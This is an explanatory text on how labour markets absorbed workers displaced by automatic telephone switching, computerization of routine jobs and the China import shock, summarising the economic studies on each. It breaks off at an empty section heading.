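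Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, a cutover reduced the share working as telephone operators by 0.66 percentage points. The share with any job, about 40% on average, hardly changed, with an estimated rise of 0.03 points. The women were also no more likely to stay in school or marry. The employment estimate is imprecise, however. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to +0.9 points, which includes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs.

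The kinds of jobs that grew make the optimistic reading more likely. The table shows how the share of *working* women in each occupation changed after a cutover, in percentage points.

| | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |

Part of the increase is arithmetic, because when one occupation shrinks, the others become a larger share of the remaining jobs even if they hire nobody. Across both age groups, this would have added only about 0.18 points to the share in secretarial work and 0.06 to the share in restaurant work, but the actual increases were 0.52 and 0.81. Those occupations probably hired women who would otherwise have become operators.

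The youngest women did worse than the employment rate implies. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, Feigenbaum and Gross's (2021) summary for the Cato Institute, reports that women aged 19 to 22 found work with similar pay, while those aged 16 to 18 were more likely to end up in lower-paid jobs. Girls who left school at 16 often waited tables instead of becoming operators, a job that had paid better than most.

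### What happened to the operators who lost their jobs

To follow women whose surnames had changed at marriage, Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a public website where people build family trees and attach census records to their ancestors. Descendants usually know a woman's maiden and married names, so they can identify her in censuses taken before and after her marriage. The researchers followed 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, or between a sixth and a fifth of the operators they were looking for. They gave more weight to the kinds of women the family trees tended to miss.

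They then matched operators with other working women from the same neighborhood, of similar age and with the same race, marital status and family background. Ten years later, operators were 24.6 percentage points more likely than these neighbors to be working as telephone operators in cities that did not convert, and 15.9 points more likely in cities that did. The difference, 8.7 points, is the estimated effect of the cutover. Comparing operators with their neighbors removes the effect of anything that affected all working women in a city, such as a local slump.

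The next table gives the same kind of estimate for three outcomes, in percentage points.

| Ten years later | Ages 16–20 at the start | Ages 21–25 | Ages 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone operator | −5.0 | −7.4 | −13.9 |
| Working at all | −4.1 | −2.6 | −6.6 |
| In a lower-paid occupation than before, among those working | +7.4 | +12.5 | +9.0 |

The oldest group lost the most operator jobs, and for every two lost, about one fewer woman was working at all. The fall in employment is less certain for the younger groups. When the researchers compared each operator only with her own matched neighbors, the fall was statistically clear only among women over 25. Older operators were also more likely to move away, which is surprising because few people at the time expected women to have long careers.

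The women who kept working lost most of the pay advantage the job had given them. Ten years later, former operators in cities without a cutover were in occupations that paid roughly 8% more than their neighbors' occupations, compared with only about 2% more in cities with one. As in the studies of electrification, these figures reflect typical pay in each occupation, not the women's own wages.

These averages include many women who would have left the job anyway, since only about a quarter of operators in unconverted cities still had it a decade later. For a woman who had meant to stay, the loss was probably much larger than the average. A small survey by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor, published in 1933, covered 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again, some of them in other cities, 33 had jobs in other industries,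 and 27 had neither kind of job. Many of those with new jobs had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

Only eight of the 78 had moved into clerical work, even though many of the younger women who came later took office jobs. Local employers were hiring typists, but few of those they hired were former operators. Telephone operation therefore appears to pass the place test, though the employment rate is somewhat uncertain, and to fail the incumbent test.

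### Why the damage was limited

Telephone companies made much of the reduction by not replacing operators who left. Up to 40% left each year, and an exchange had two or three years' notice of a cutover. AT&T also hired temporary operators for the last months before the switch. Most of the lost jobs were therefore openings that younger women would have filled, and the workforce aged. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 made up 68% of the industry's operators in 1920 but only 28% in 1940.

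Those younger women also reached working age while offices were expanding. About 20% of women working outside farming had white-collar jobs in 1900, and by 1950 nearly half did. The comparison between cities removes this national trend, so the trend can't by itself explain why secretarial work grew more after a cutover. Feigenbaum and Gross considered several explanations. Cheaper telephone service doesn't explain the growth, because telephone companies usually raised their rates at a cutover, and dialing saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year. In the task model's terms, the productivity effect was close to zero. The technology also didn't create many related jobs for women, since most of the technicians who maintained it were men.

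Feigenbaum and Gross favor the new-task effect as an explanation, in which employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor who had never been able to compete with the telephone company for staff might now hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. In an earlier version of *Answering the Call of Automation* (2020), they also found that job advertisements for the growing occupations increased after cutovers, which suggests that employers wanted more of these workers.

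This is good indirect evidence, but the restaurant jobs, which grew more, do not follow the same pattern. Some of them may have come from employers hiring more women at lower pay. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in wages, but their wage data are too imprecise to rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

Absorption also depended on the local economy. In the cities that the first years of the Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after cutovers, and it fell more where the slump was worse. Young women also fared worse in manufacturing cities, where most jobs were for men. The same technology did more harm where demand was weak, as with the concrete plants that cut jobs when electricity became cheaper.

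The small size of the shock also helped. A cutover removed about 2% of young women's jobs in a city, and most cities had not yet converted. No one has measured how much turnover, office growth, the staggered rollout and the small size of the shock each contributed to the good outcome, and the first three happened together nearly everywhere.

### How far the results apply to other workers

Many operators expected to stop working when they married. In the linked sample of operators and their neighbors, 71% of the women who were single at the start had married ten years later, and only 41% of all the women were still working. The results are therefore a limited guide to what happens to displaced workers who expect to earn a living until they are 65. A man who lost his trade at 24 would usually have needed another job, and he might have spent years looking for one or taken a large pay cut.

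Marriage also makes the harm harder to measure, because census records don't show whether a married woman was glad to stop working or had given up looking for a decent job. If many operators had given up, the pay figures understate the harm, since they cover only women who found work. Weak evidence suggests that the switch to automatic exchanges also pushed some older single operators into marriage.

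The results for operators over 25 are a better guide to how displacement affects people with careers than the average for all operators, because these women had stayed in a job that most women left. They still differ from most workers today. Cutovers reduced their employment more than that of younger operators.

The good results for younger women may not hold for everyone. White, American-born women could apply for office jobs that were closed to many others. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that would-be operators had pushed other groups out of clerical and service work, but that doesn't show that a Black woman who lost a job in the same city would have found another as easily.

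Mechanical switching also did not automate related occupations such as typing, so offices still needed clerical workers and hired people who would otherwise have become operators. If the machines had been able to do clerical work too, those jobs would not have been available.

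## Computers and the decline of routine jobs, 1980 to 2019

Many young women who would otherwise have become telephone operators took typing jobs instead. After 1980 typing jobs declined too, as offices bought computers, and so did jobs for drafters, assemblers and welders. Unlike the telephone dial, which replaced one task in one industry, computers reached nearly every industry and kept getting cheaper for forty years. The evidence on individual workers is better for this period than for the earlier episodes because researchers can follow the same people's actual pay for decades instead of inferring it from their occupations.

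### Why computers replaced rule-based work first

For most of this period, a programmer could automate a task only by writing down every step. This is easy for payroll, where the steps are to multiply hours by the hourly rate, subtract the tax and print the check, but much harder for calming an angry customer, because nobody can list in advance what to say. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) built on this difference in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, arguing that computers replace workers in mental and physical tasks that follow explicit rules, and make workers more productive at solving unfamiliar problems and at complex communication.

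Economists call a job made up mostly of rule-based tasks a *routine job*. The name doesn't mean that the work is easy. Adding a long column of figures without a mistake takes more concentration than sweeping a cluttered room, but for decades the adding was the only one of the two that a computer could do. The theory sorts work roughly like this:

| | Mental work | Physical work |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows explicit rules** | Bookkeeping, typing: computers replace workers | Repetitive assembly, sorting: computer-controlled machines replace workers |
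| **Needs judgment or adaptation** | Management, design, persuasion: computers make workers more productive | Cleaning, waiting tables: computers have little direct effect |

As computing gets cheaper, an employer will pay a clerk to do calculations only if the clerk costs no more than the machine. But an hour of work by an engineer who uses those calculations becomes worth more to her employer, because she can now test twenty designs in the time that one used to take.

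The American data fit this account. Autor and colleagues found that workers did fewer routine tasks and more non-routine mental work where computers spread more, even within the same industry, occupation or education group. They estimate that such changes in tasks explain 60% of the rise in demand for college-educated workers, relative to other workers, between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of the effect came from changes within occupations. A secretary in 1998 might type much less than one in 1970 and spend the time organizing meetings, though the census would record the same job. These are associations, and firms that were already reorganizing their work may have been more likely to buy computers.

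### Fewer jobs in the middle, more at both ends

Most routine jobs paid mid-range wages. As they declined, the shares of workers in well-paid professional and managerial jobs and in low-paid service jobs both grew, a pattern economists call *job polarization*. David Autor measured it in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) by adding up sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs, which made up about 60% of American employment in 1979, 49% in 2007 and 46% in 2012. The share fell by about 4 percentage points per decade until 2007, then by 3 points in the next five years. Computers caused only part of this decline, since Chinese imports also eliminated many factory jobs after 2000.

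The theory of routine tasks explains the growth in high-paid jobs better than the growth in low-paid ones, because computers did little to make cleaners or waiters more productive. Autor and Dorn (2009), in *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs*, use consumer demand to help explain the growth in low-paid jobs. People prefer variety to more of the same thing, so when manufactured goods get cheaper, they spend some of the savings on restaurant meals and child care, which still need workers. This is the productivity effect of the task model, but it creates jobs in a different and often worse-paid line of work.

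Autor and Dorn tested the idea by comparing local labor markets between 1980 and 2005. Compared with other areas, those that had specialized in routine work adopted more information technology, and more of their less-skilled workers moved into service jobs. Earnings there grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale, and skilled workers moved in. These areas adjusted fairly well by the place test, at least until 2005.

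### Fewer people entered routine jobs

Routine employment can shrink because workers leave routine jobs or because fewer people start them. Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polarization*, separated these two causes in France using payroll records for about 1.9 million workers from 1984 to 2021. They sorted jobs into manual, routine and abstract (managerial, professional or technical) and counted how many people aged 25 to 64 moved between these groups or in and out of work each year.

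The routine share of French employment was roughly flat until 1994 and then fell steadily. Movement in and out of work added about 0.25 percentage points a year to the routine share before 1994 and subtracted about 0.1 points a year afterward. This changed because the number of people entering routine jobs from outside employment fell sharply, mostly in clerical, administrative and supervisory jobs. Routine workers also became less likely to leave work altogether, whereas mass displacement would have made them more likely to leave.

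Meanwhile, net movement from routine to abstract jobs continued at a nearly constant rate of just over half a percentage point of employment a year. Workers without a college degree accounted for 76% of this movement. There was no net movement from routine to manual jobs. Manual employment grew because people who had not been working took manual jobs.

These categories are broad enough to hide some losses. A machinist who becomes a lower-paid office clerk stays in the routine group, and the French records count many self-employed people as out of work. Still, the main result doesn't seem unique to France. Cerina and colleagues report that earlier research on the United States also traced the decline mainly to fewer people entering routine jobs from outside employment, especially the young and less educated.

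This kind of adjustment can leave people out of work even though they never lose a job. The young women who could no longer become telephone operators mostly found other work, but many of the Americans who would once have taken routine jobs did not. Cortes (2019), in *The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, found that men with little education and women with a moderate amount accounted for most of the decline in routine employment. People in these groups used to work mainly in routine jobs and have become increasingly likely to be out of work.

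Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu, in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, likewise found that these groups account for much of the growth in low-paid manual work and in the number of people without jobs. But when they simulated an improvement in automation in a model of the labor market, the model reproduced only a fairly small part of these changes. Something else must have kept many of these people out of work, or computers must have affected them in ways the model leaves out.

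### The pay of Americans who already held routine jobs

Workers can keep their jobs and still fall behind in pay. The best American evidence comes from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed the same families since 1968. Cortes (2016) used it in *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* to track people who started in routine jobs. Lehr and Restrepo (2024) reanalyzed his data in *Optimal Gradualism*, comparing people who held routine jobs in 1985 with people in other jobs who had the same education, union membership, age and other characteristics. By 2007, the routine group's wages had grown 16% less.

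This loss is relative to the earnings of comparable workers. If a comparable worker earned $60,000 in 2007, someone who had started in a routine job would have earned about $50,000, which could still be more than he earned in 1985. It is also unclear how much of the estimated loss reflects time out of work. In one note, Lehr and Restrepo attribute the loss partly to non-employment, but in another they say their method does not account for it.

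Lehr and Restrepo also estimated that pay in routine jobs fell by 22% to 30% relative to other jobs for a given worker, depending on the method. In their preferred estimates, the relative pay of people who had held routine jobs in 1985 fell by about 70% as much. It would have hardly fallen if they had all quickly found equally good work elsewhere, and would have fallen by the full amount if none had left. Lehr and Restrepo infer that only 2.7% a year moved out of the disrupted jobs. Salespeople seem to have escaped the fall much more than clerical, production and transport workers, although the estimates for separate occupations are imprecise.

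Cortes found that workers who moved up from routine to abstract jobs had mostly been among the best paid in routine work, while those who moved to manual jobs had mostly been among the worst paid. In his later article, he reports that wages grew much more slowly over the long run for men who stayed in routine jobs than for men who left, including those who left for lower-skill manual jobs.

The result shows that keeping a routine job gave little protection against the decline, but not necessarily that more men should have left. People who change occupation often do so because they have a good offer, and a wage comparison leaves out anyone who quit and never found another job, so a man who stayed might have done even worse by leaving. The result also covers only men, while most clerical workers were women.

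Lehr and Restrepo fitted a model to these losses to estimate how long they would last. In the model, the disrupted group's income falls by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and recovers by 2025, when a clerk who was 30 in 1985 would be 70. Part of the recovery comes from generational turnover, because the model treats each household as a family line in which a younger worker eventually replaces the older one and starts in an undisrupted job.

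### Declining occupations in Sweden

Swedish records show a much milder result. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) used American government handbooks to find occupations whose US employment fell by more than 25% between 1984 and 2016. They matched these to detailed Swedish occupational categories and followed about 877,000 Swedes, aged 25 to 36 in 1985, until 2013. Using American declines made local events in Sweden less likely to distort the comparison. About 13% of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that later declined, including 8% in occupations whose decline was linked to technology.

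Workers in declining occupations earned about 5% less in total over the 28 years than people of the same age, sex, education, initial earnings and home county. They also worked about six months less, out of an average of 23 years. When Edin and colleagues compared people in similar occupations and industries, the losses fell to about 2% of earnings and two months of work. Results were similar for declining occupations with and without a link to technology.

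The smaller figure comes from a fairer comparison, but it also reflects a smaller shock, because the comparison narrows the gap in employment growth between declining and other occupations. To allow for this, the researchers measured the loss of earnings relative to the fall in employment. If an occupation shrank by 10% relative to others, its original workers lost roughly 1% of their career earnings. Most of the adjustment came from people changing occupation.

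Edin and colleagues think that even these figures probably overstate the harm. A gap of 5% could mean that workers in declining occupations lost 3% while cheaper technology raised everyone else's earnings by 2%. The argument fails if displaced typists crowded into similar occupations and pushed down pay there, because the comparison group would have earned less too. When the researchers excluded broad occupations that contained both declining and stable jobs, the estimated losses rose to between 3% and 6%, so crowding may have lowered the comparison group's pay a little.

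Swedish workers who had been in the bottom third of their occupation's pay scale in 1985 fared worse than average, losing 8% to 11% of their later earnings and more than a year of work. If changing occupation were easy, we would expect the best-paid workers to lose the most instead. A highly paid typist who becomes a cashier is unlikely to be as good at her new job as she was at typing, while a badly paid typist who makes the same move gives up little.

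Edin and colleagues attribute the larger losses of low-paid workers to the time they need to find new work. Someone who chose typing despite earning little at it probably had even worse prospects as a cashier. She will take longer to persuade an employer to hire her, and she may have to change occupations at a bad time because her firm has closed. The best typists can look for a new occupation while they still have a job.

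The American loss of 16% and the Swedish loss of 2% to 5% differ less than they seem. The American figure is the gap at the end of 22 years, while the Swedish figure covers total earnings, including the early years when losses were small. If the American gap had grown steadily from zero to 16%, it would have averaged about 8%. The American study also compares routine workers with everyone else, including professionals whose pay was rising fast, while the strictest Swedish comparison is between workers in similar occupations.

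Sweden's retraining programs and strong unions may also help explain why the losses were small. But in an earlier version of their paper, Edin and colleagues also found modest, though less precise, average losses in the United States, so Swedish policy is unlikely to be the main reason. They put more weight on the slow pace of the decline, which let employers shrink an occupation by hiring fewer people and waiting for others to retire. They warn that faster change could be harder on workers. Change that reaches highly skilled occupations, which this decline largely spared, could also be harder on them.

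### Losing a job after the occupation has changed

A slow decline in an occupation is much harder on someone who is laid off partway through it. A drafter who works on paper can keep her job for years after most firms have switched to computers if her own firm has not. If that firm closes, she has to apply for jobs that require software she has never used.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used a collection of nearly all online job advertisements to calculate how much computer and software requirements rose in each occupation between 2007 and 2017. They then examined a national survey of people who had lost their jobs through no fault of their own. Earnings fell most for those whose old occupation had added the most computer requirements.

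Braxton and Taska estimate that technological change, by creating new skill requirements, accounts for 45% of the decline in earnings after job loss. They attribute this result to workers who left the most affected occupations for jobs that still used their old skills but paid less.

Technology can affect how much laid-off workers earn afterwards even when it did not cause the layoff, as when a drafter loses her job because falling house prices bankrupted her construction firm. Counting only the people whom machines directly replaced would therefore miss much of the harm. The estimate assumes, however, that the rise in computer requirements caused the larger earnings losses. Occupations that added many such requirements may have differed in other ways, for instance by paying a wage premium that laid-off workers would have lost anyway.

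The economist Sarah Bana compared Americans who lost jobs in the same state and year but in different occupations. Those whose occupations were shrinking locally stayed out of work longer and earned less once they found a job. Many of them were probably competing with former colleagues for a falling number of openings.

### Why the losses came in recessions

In recessions, many workers have to make that search at once. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that nearly all of the fall in routine employment since the mid-1980s happened in and around recessions. Routine jobs lost in earlier recessions came back, but those lost in the recessions that ended in 1991, 2001 and 2009 did not, even though output recovered. Employment in other jobs fell less or soon started growing again.

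This could explain why total employment recovered so slowly after those three recessions. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that it would have recovered much faster if routine jobs had rebounded as they did after earlier downturns.

Employers have reasons to make such changes in a slump. They may install new systems when there is little production to disrupt, as the concrete plants did in the Depression. A manager may also keep a longtime bookkeeper while business is good, then lay the bookkeeper off in a recession and buy software instead of hiring a replacement.

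The timing of the decline matters a lot to workers, even if the total is the same. Suppose a group of firms has 500 routine workers, of whom 10 retire each year, and will need 50 fewer after ten years. If the firms cut 5 jobs a year, retirements cover all the cuts and no one has to be laid off. If they cut all 50 during a two-year recession, retirements cover only 20, and the firms lay off 30 workers, who then have to look for new jobs when few employers are hiring.

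The Swedish data show a similar pattern. The total losses Edin and colleagues measured built up gradually, but yearly losses were larger in the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s.

It is less certain that computers caused the bunching. Many routine jobs are in construction and manufacturing, which shrink in most recessions with or without new technology. That can explain why the jobs disappeared but not why they failed to return. The surge in Chinese imports after 2001 and the collapse of home building before 2009 might explain why they didn't. With only three recessions to study, researchers can't easily separate these causes.

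International evidence is a more serious problem for the theory. Computers spread through all rich countries, so slow recoveries in routine employment should have appeared in many of them. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. They found that outside the United States, employment did not recover more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, even in industries that used a lot of routine labor. Computers may have caused the long-run decline in routine jobs, while something particular to the United States, such as the ease of laying people off, may have made the losses there so sudden and lasting.

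The evidence on entry into routine jobs also qualifies the theory. If most of the decline came from reduced hiring, many of the people whom a recession hit were young people who left school when few employers were hiring clerks, rather than long-serving clerks. Both groups, like the telephone operators, could experience a slow national trend as a sudden change.

### Full employment and who benefited from it

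By the usual measures of total employment and average pay, computerization passes the whole-economy test. It never produced the mass unemployment that some people feared. American unemployment fell to an average of 4.0% in 2000, after several years of heavy business investment in computers. It rose after the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but by 2019 it had fallen to 3.7%, the lowest yearly average in half a century. Many new workers found jobs in occupations that computers had created or greatly enlarged, such as software development and technical support. In Sweden, average pay rose for men and women of every age and education level between the mid-1980s and 2013.

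However, the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The employment rate among American men aged 25 to 54 fell from about 89% in 2000 to about 86% in 2019, even though unemployment was lower in 2019. Imports, poor health and criminal records all contributed to the fall, and modeling by Cortes and colleagues suggests that automation alone explains only a limited part of it. The fall still weakens low unemployment as evidence that displaced workers were absorbed, because the less-educated men who used to do routine work are among those most likely to be missing from the workforce.

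Areas with many routine jobs pass the place test by a narrower margin. Other work became available there and skilled workers moved in, but much of the new work for less-educated residents was in low-paid services.

Results on the incumbent test varied by worker. The average Swede in a declining occupation nearly passed, with a loss of a few percent over a career. American workers in routine jobs failed, because their wages were still well below those of comparable workers 22 years later. The lowest-paid Swedes also failed, even though Sweden spends heavily on helping people change jobs.

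## The surge of Chinese imports after 2000

Chinese products made up 2.0% of the manufactured goods used in the United States in 2000 and 7.9% in 2007, and then their share leveled off. These imports eliminated jobs, as electric motors and computers had, but they arrived much faster than those technologies had spread. They also hit towns that economists can identify from what the local factories made. The episode therefore tests how well labor markets absorb displaced workers when many jobs disappear from the same places within a few years.

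China had been opening to foreign trade since the early 1990s. In 2000 the United States granted it permanent normal trade relations, and in 2001 China joined the World Trade Organization. *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) describes how whole American industries, including textiles and furniture, then came under pressure.

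These industries were part of manufacturing, which paid unusually well for workers without a four-year degree. In 2000, 40% of such workers in manufacturing were in the top third of American earners, compared with 23% in other industries.

### Why economists expected little harm

Few economists expected lasting damage to particular towns. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) explains the reasoning with the furniture factories around Hickory, North Carolina. If workers can easily change industries and move, those who lose furniture jobs will look for work in shops, warehouses and other cities. This competition will slightly lower pay for similar workers everywhere, so a former furniture worker in Hickory will be hardly worse off than a service worker in Houston or Miami. If 10,000 displaced workers spread through a national market of 50 million, for example,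 they add only 0.02% to the supply of labor.

Earlier research gave reasons to doubt this. It had found that people who lost jobs in mass layoffs tended to earn less permanently, and that less-educated workers rarely left a town after a downturn. But many economists and officials remained confident for nearly two decades after China's exports took off.

### How to measure a town's exposure to imports

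Autor, Dorn and Hanson compared 722 commuting zones with different exposure to Chinese imports. They calculated each zone's exposure by weighting each industry's import growth by its share of the zone's jobs in 2000. Import growth is the rise in imports from China as a percentage of the American market for that industry's goods.

Suppose factories provide 25% of the jobs in each of two towns. In the first, 20% of workers make furniture and 5% process food. In the second, 2% make furniture and 23% process food. If Chinese imports grow by an amount equal to 20% of the American furniture market and 1% of the processed food market, the first town's exposure is 0.20 × 20 + 0.05 × 1 = 4.05 percentage points, and the second's is 0.02 × 20 + 0.23 × 1 = 0.63. The researchers adjusted for manufacturing's share of jobs in each zone, so their results depend on what a zone's factories made rather than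 on what share of its workers they employed.

Imports can also rise for reasons unrelated to China. In a housing boom, Americans buy more furniture from both Chinese and American factories, so a simple comparison would make imports look harmless. To avoid this, the researchers used only the part of import growth they could predict from China's sales to eight other rich countries, such as Germany and Japan. If sales of Chinese furniture also grew rapidly there, the likely cause was cheaper production in China.

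### Lower employment rates in exposed areas

By 2019, each percentage point of exposure had reduced the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job by 1.79 points in jobs data and 1.67 points in household surveys. Average exposure grew by 0.89 points per decade, which implies a fall of 1.59 or 1.49 points in the average zone. Autor, Dorn and Hanson report the midpoint, 1.54 points, or 55% of the total decline in the manufacturing employment rate. Because this estimate comes from comparing zones, it leaves out effects that were the same in every zone.

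Other local employers did little to make up for the loss. The fall in the overall employment rate was 86% as large as the fall in the manufacturing employment rate (again the midpoint of two estimates, 97% and 74%). In an average zone with 100,000 working-age adults, that means about 1,540 fewer people with factory jobs and 1,320 fewer with any job.

In exposed zones, the employment rate had not recovered by 2019, nine years after the import surge leveled off, and income per person grew more slowly than elsewhere. Government payments made up only a small part of the difference. Most of the increase in payments came from Social Security and Medicare, which mainly support people who have retired or can't work. Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that helped some workers who lost jobs to imports, had almost no effect on average income in these zones, according to Brookings' *On the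 persistence of the China shock*.

Equally exposed places could fare very differently. North Hickory and Raleigh-Cary, both in North Carolina, were among the 5% of zones most exposed to Chinese imports. In 2000, 43% of North Hickory's working-age adults had factory jobs and 16% had a bachelor's degree. In Raleigh-Cary, 17% had factory jobs and 34% had a degree.

The lasting fall in employment nationwide came from zones with relatively few graduates. For every ten factory jobs these zones lost, about four other jobs disappeared, presumably because local shops and suppliers lost customers. In zones with more graduates, the employment rate eventually rose, largely because people moved away. A surge of imports from Japan between 1975 and 1985 had no detectable effect on local employment rates. It mostly hit richer areas with more graduates and patents.

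Like the areas hit by Chinese imports, American coal-mining areas recovered slowly when their industry shrank after 1980. Their employment rates were still lower 26 years later, and hardly anyone had moved away in the first two decades. The effect on the average area was much smaller, since few places mined coal.

### New jobs went to new workers

The 2021 study could measure how many people in a zone had jobs, but not whether they were the same people as before. To find out, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Places versus people*, tracked individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. They matched census and tax records to the reports of each worker's pay that employers file with the state every quarter for unemployment insurance. They could then tell whether a nursing aide who worked in an exposed zone in 2019 had worked in a local factory in 2000, had lived elsewhere, or had still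 been a child.

The next table compares a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with an average zone. Changes in jobs are percentages of the working-age population in 2000, and the change in the employment rate is in percentage points.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | −1.0 |

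Places exposed to Chinese imports lost about one in seven of their manufacturing jobs and never regained them. But employers outside manufacturing hired so many people after 2010 that by 2019 these places had gained jobs overall, compared with less exposed areas. More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the rest were in shops, restaurants and hotels.

Most of the new jobs paid less than the old ones. More than 80% of the lost factory jobs had paid wages in the middle or top third of American earnings. Of the net gain in jobs, 62% was in the bottom third and 6% in the top third.

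Few former factory workers took these jobs. Local moves from manufacturing into other industries accounted for only 14% of the fall in manufacturing jobs and 6% of the growth in other jobs. The table below breaks down the total gain of 2.1% by where the workers came from.

| Source of the change in jobs by 2019 | % of working-age population in 2000 |
|---|---|
| People under 18 in 2000 who later started work | +1.68 |
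| Adults with no recorded job in 2000 who later started work | +1.04 |
| Workers who left employment | −0.42 |
| Fewer workers leaving for jobs in other zones | +0.29 |
| Fewer workers arriving from other zones | −0.58 |
| Fewer workers passing the age of 64 (the remainder) | +0.10 |
| Total | +2.11 |

The second row includes many immigrants who took their first American job after 2000. Women accounted for nearly three quarters of the net gain in jobs and college graduates for about nine tenths. US-born Hispanic workers and immigrants, mostly Asian, also accounted for a large share of the gain. White and Black US-born workers without a degree bore almost all of the net losses.

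Manufacturing employment shrank mainly because fewer young people took factory jobs. Lower hiring of people who were under 18 in 2000 explains 56% of the decline. Young people stopped taking telephone switchboard and routine office jobs in much the same way. But the change came faster in towns exposed to Chinese imports, where the number of jobs took more than a decade to recover.

### How jobs recovered while employment rates stayed low

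The two studies seem to disagree mostly because they divide the number of jobs by different populations. One found no recovery in exposed zones using the employment rate, which divides jobs by the number of people living in a place at the time. The 2025 study, which divides jobs by the number of people who lived there in 2000, found that these zones more than regained their lost jobs.

Suppose two towns each start with 10,000 working-age adults, 7,000 of whom have jobs, and nothing changes in the first. The second is more exposed to imports, and by 2019 it has 7,210 jobs and 10,450 working-age adults. It has gained 210 jobs, but its employment rate has fallen from 70% to 69%. These figures roughly match the actual estimates.

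The 2021 and 2025 studies nearly agree on how much the employment rate fell. The 2021 estimate from data on jobs, rescaled to one standard deviation of exposure, is a fall of about 1.0 percentage point by 2019, the same as in the 2025 study. But the 2025 estimate is imprecise. It is statistically significant for 2010 but not for 2019, so the evidence for a lasting fall in the employment rate is weaker than for the loss of factory jobs.

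The two studies differ on population. The 2021 study found no clear effect on the number of working-age adults, while the 2025 study found that exposed zones grew 3% to 5% more than others, depending on how the researchers adjusted for earlier population trends. Much of the recovery in jobs depends on this growth. If exposed zones were going to attract more people anyway, the imports may not have caused the recovery. However, the number of young adults in these zones fell at first and began to grow quickly only several years after the surge started, which makes a long-standing trend a less likely explanation.

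### Why so few workers moved away

In standard models, people leave a town that loses its factories until wages and job prospects there catch up with those elsewhere. Commenting on the 2021 study, Marianne Bertrand (2021) noted that this had broadly not happened. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found a clear fall in population only among immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39.

The linked records show that workers in exposed zones became less likely to take a job in another zone than similar workers elsewhere, so the exposed zones kept many of their older workers. Fewer workers also arrived from other zones. White workers accounted for both changes.

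Autor and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more displaced workers didn't move. Moving costs money, and people who have just lost a job may depend on relatives nearby. Falling house prices make it cheaper to stay, and they can also trap owners who owe more than their houses would sell for. The places a furniture worker would consider moving to may have lost factories too. The data can't show which reason mattered most.

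Some of the new jobs may also exist because former factory workers stayed in town. As they retire, Social Security and Medicare bring in federal money, which they spend at clinics and pharmacies. Younger people then move in to do that work and bring children who need teachers. Autor and colleagues raise this possibility but have not tested it. It fits the growth they found in health care, schools and the number of elderly residents.

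### What happened to the factory workers

The 2025 study also followed people who had manufacturing jobs in 2000, leaving out those who had since turned 65. For every 1,000 such workers in a zone one standard deviation more exposed than average, the differences by 2019 were:

- 12 fewer still worked in manufacturing in the same zone.
- 16 fewer worked in another zone.
- 25 more worked outside manufacturing in the same zone.

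These changes leave about 3 fewer people per 1,000 in work, compared with nearly 10 fewer in 2010. Most of these workers therefore found jobs again, though it often took years.

Their pay suffered more. Workers who had started in the bottom or middle third of earners became much less likely to reach the top third, even those in the middle third who kept a manufacturing job in the same zone. The best-paid third lost jobs in the first decade but had nearly caught up by 2019. Autor and colleagues conclude that the original workers did not fully recover their lost earnings.

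These averages cover everyone who worked in manufacturing in an exposed zone, including people whose factories never laid anyone off, so the losses for those who were laid off must have been much larger. *Trade Liberalization and Labor-Market Gains*, a 2023 draft by Pierce, Schott and Tello-Trillo, gives some idea of where displaced workers went. Manufacturing workers in more exposed counties were especially likely to move into low-skill services such as retail and temp agencies. They were also more likely to be earning less after seven years, even before adjusting for inflation.

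The best-known estimate of workers' total losses comes from *Trade Adjustment* (2014), in which Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Jae Song used Social Security records to compare manufacturing workers by industry instead of by place. They added up the earnings from 1992 to 2007 of people who worked in manufacturing in 1991. Over those 16 years, workers in heavily exposed industries (at the 75th percentile) lost nearly half a year's initial pay relative to workers in lightly exposed ones (at the 25th percentile).

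Spread evenly, that is about 3% of pay a year, which is also an average across people who kept their jobs and people who lost them. Low-wage workers lost more, partly because they often moved to other manufacturing jobs that Chinese imports hit next. High-wage workers could change employers with little loss.

The loss is similar in size to the 2% to 5% that Swedes in declining occupations lost over their careers. But the American figure compares two groups of manufacturing workers who were both exposed to Chinese imports to some degree, and it covers a period that ends in 2007, before the Great Recession.

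### Did service jobs replace the factory jobs?

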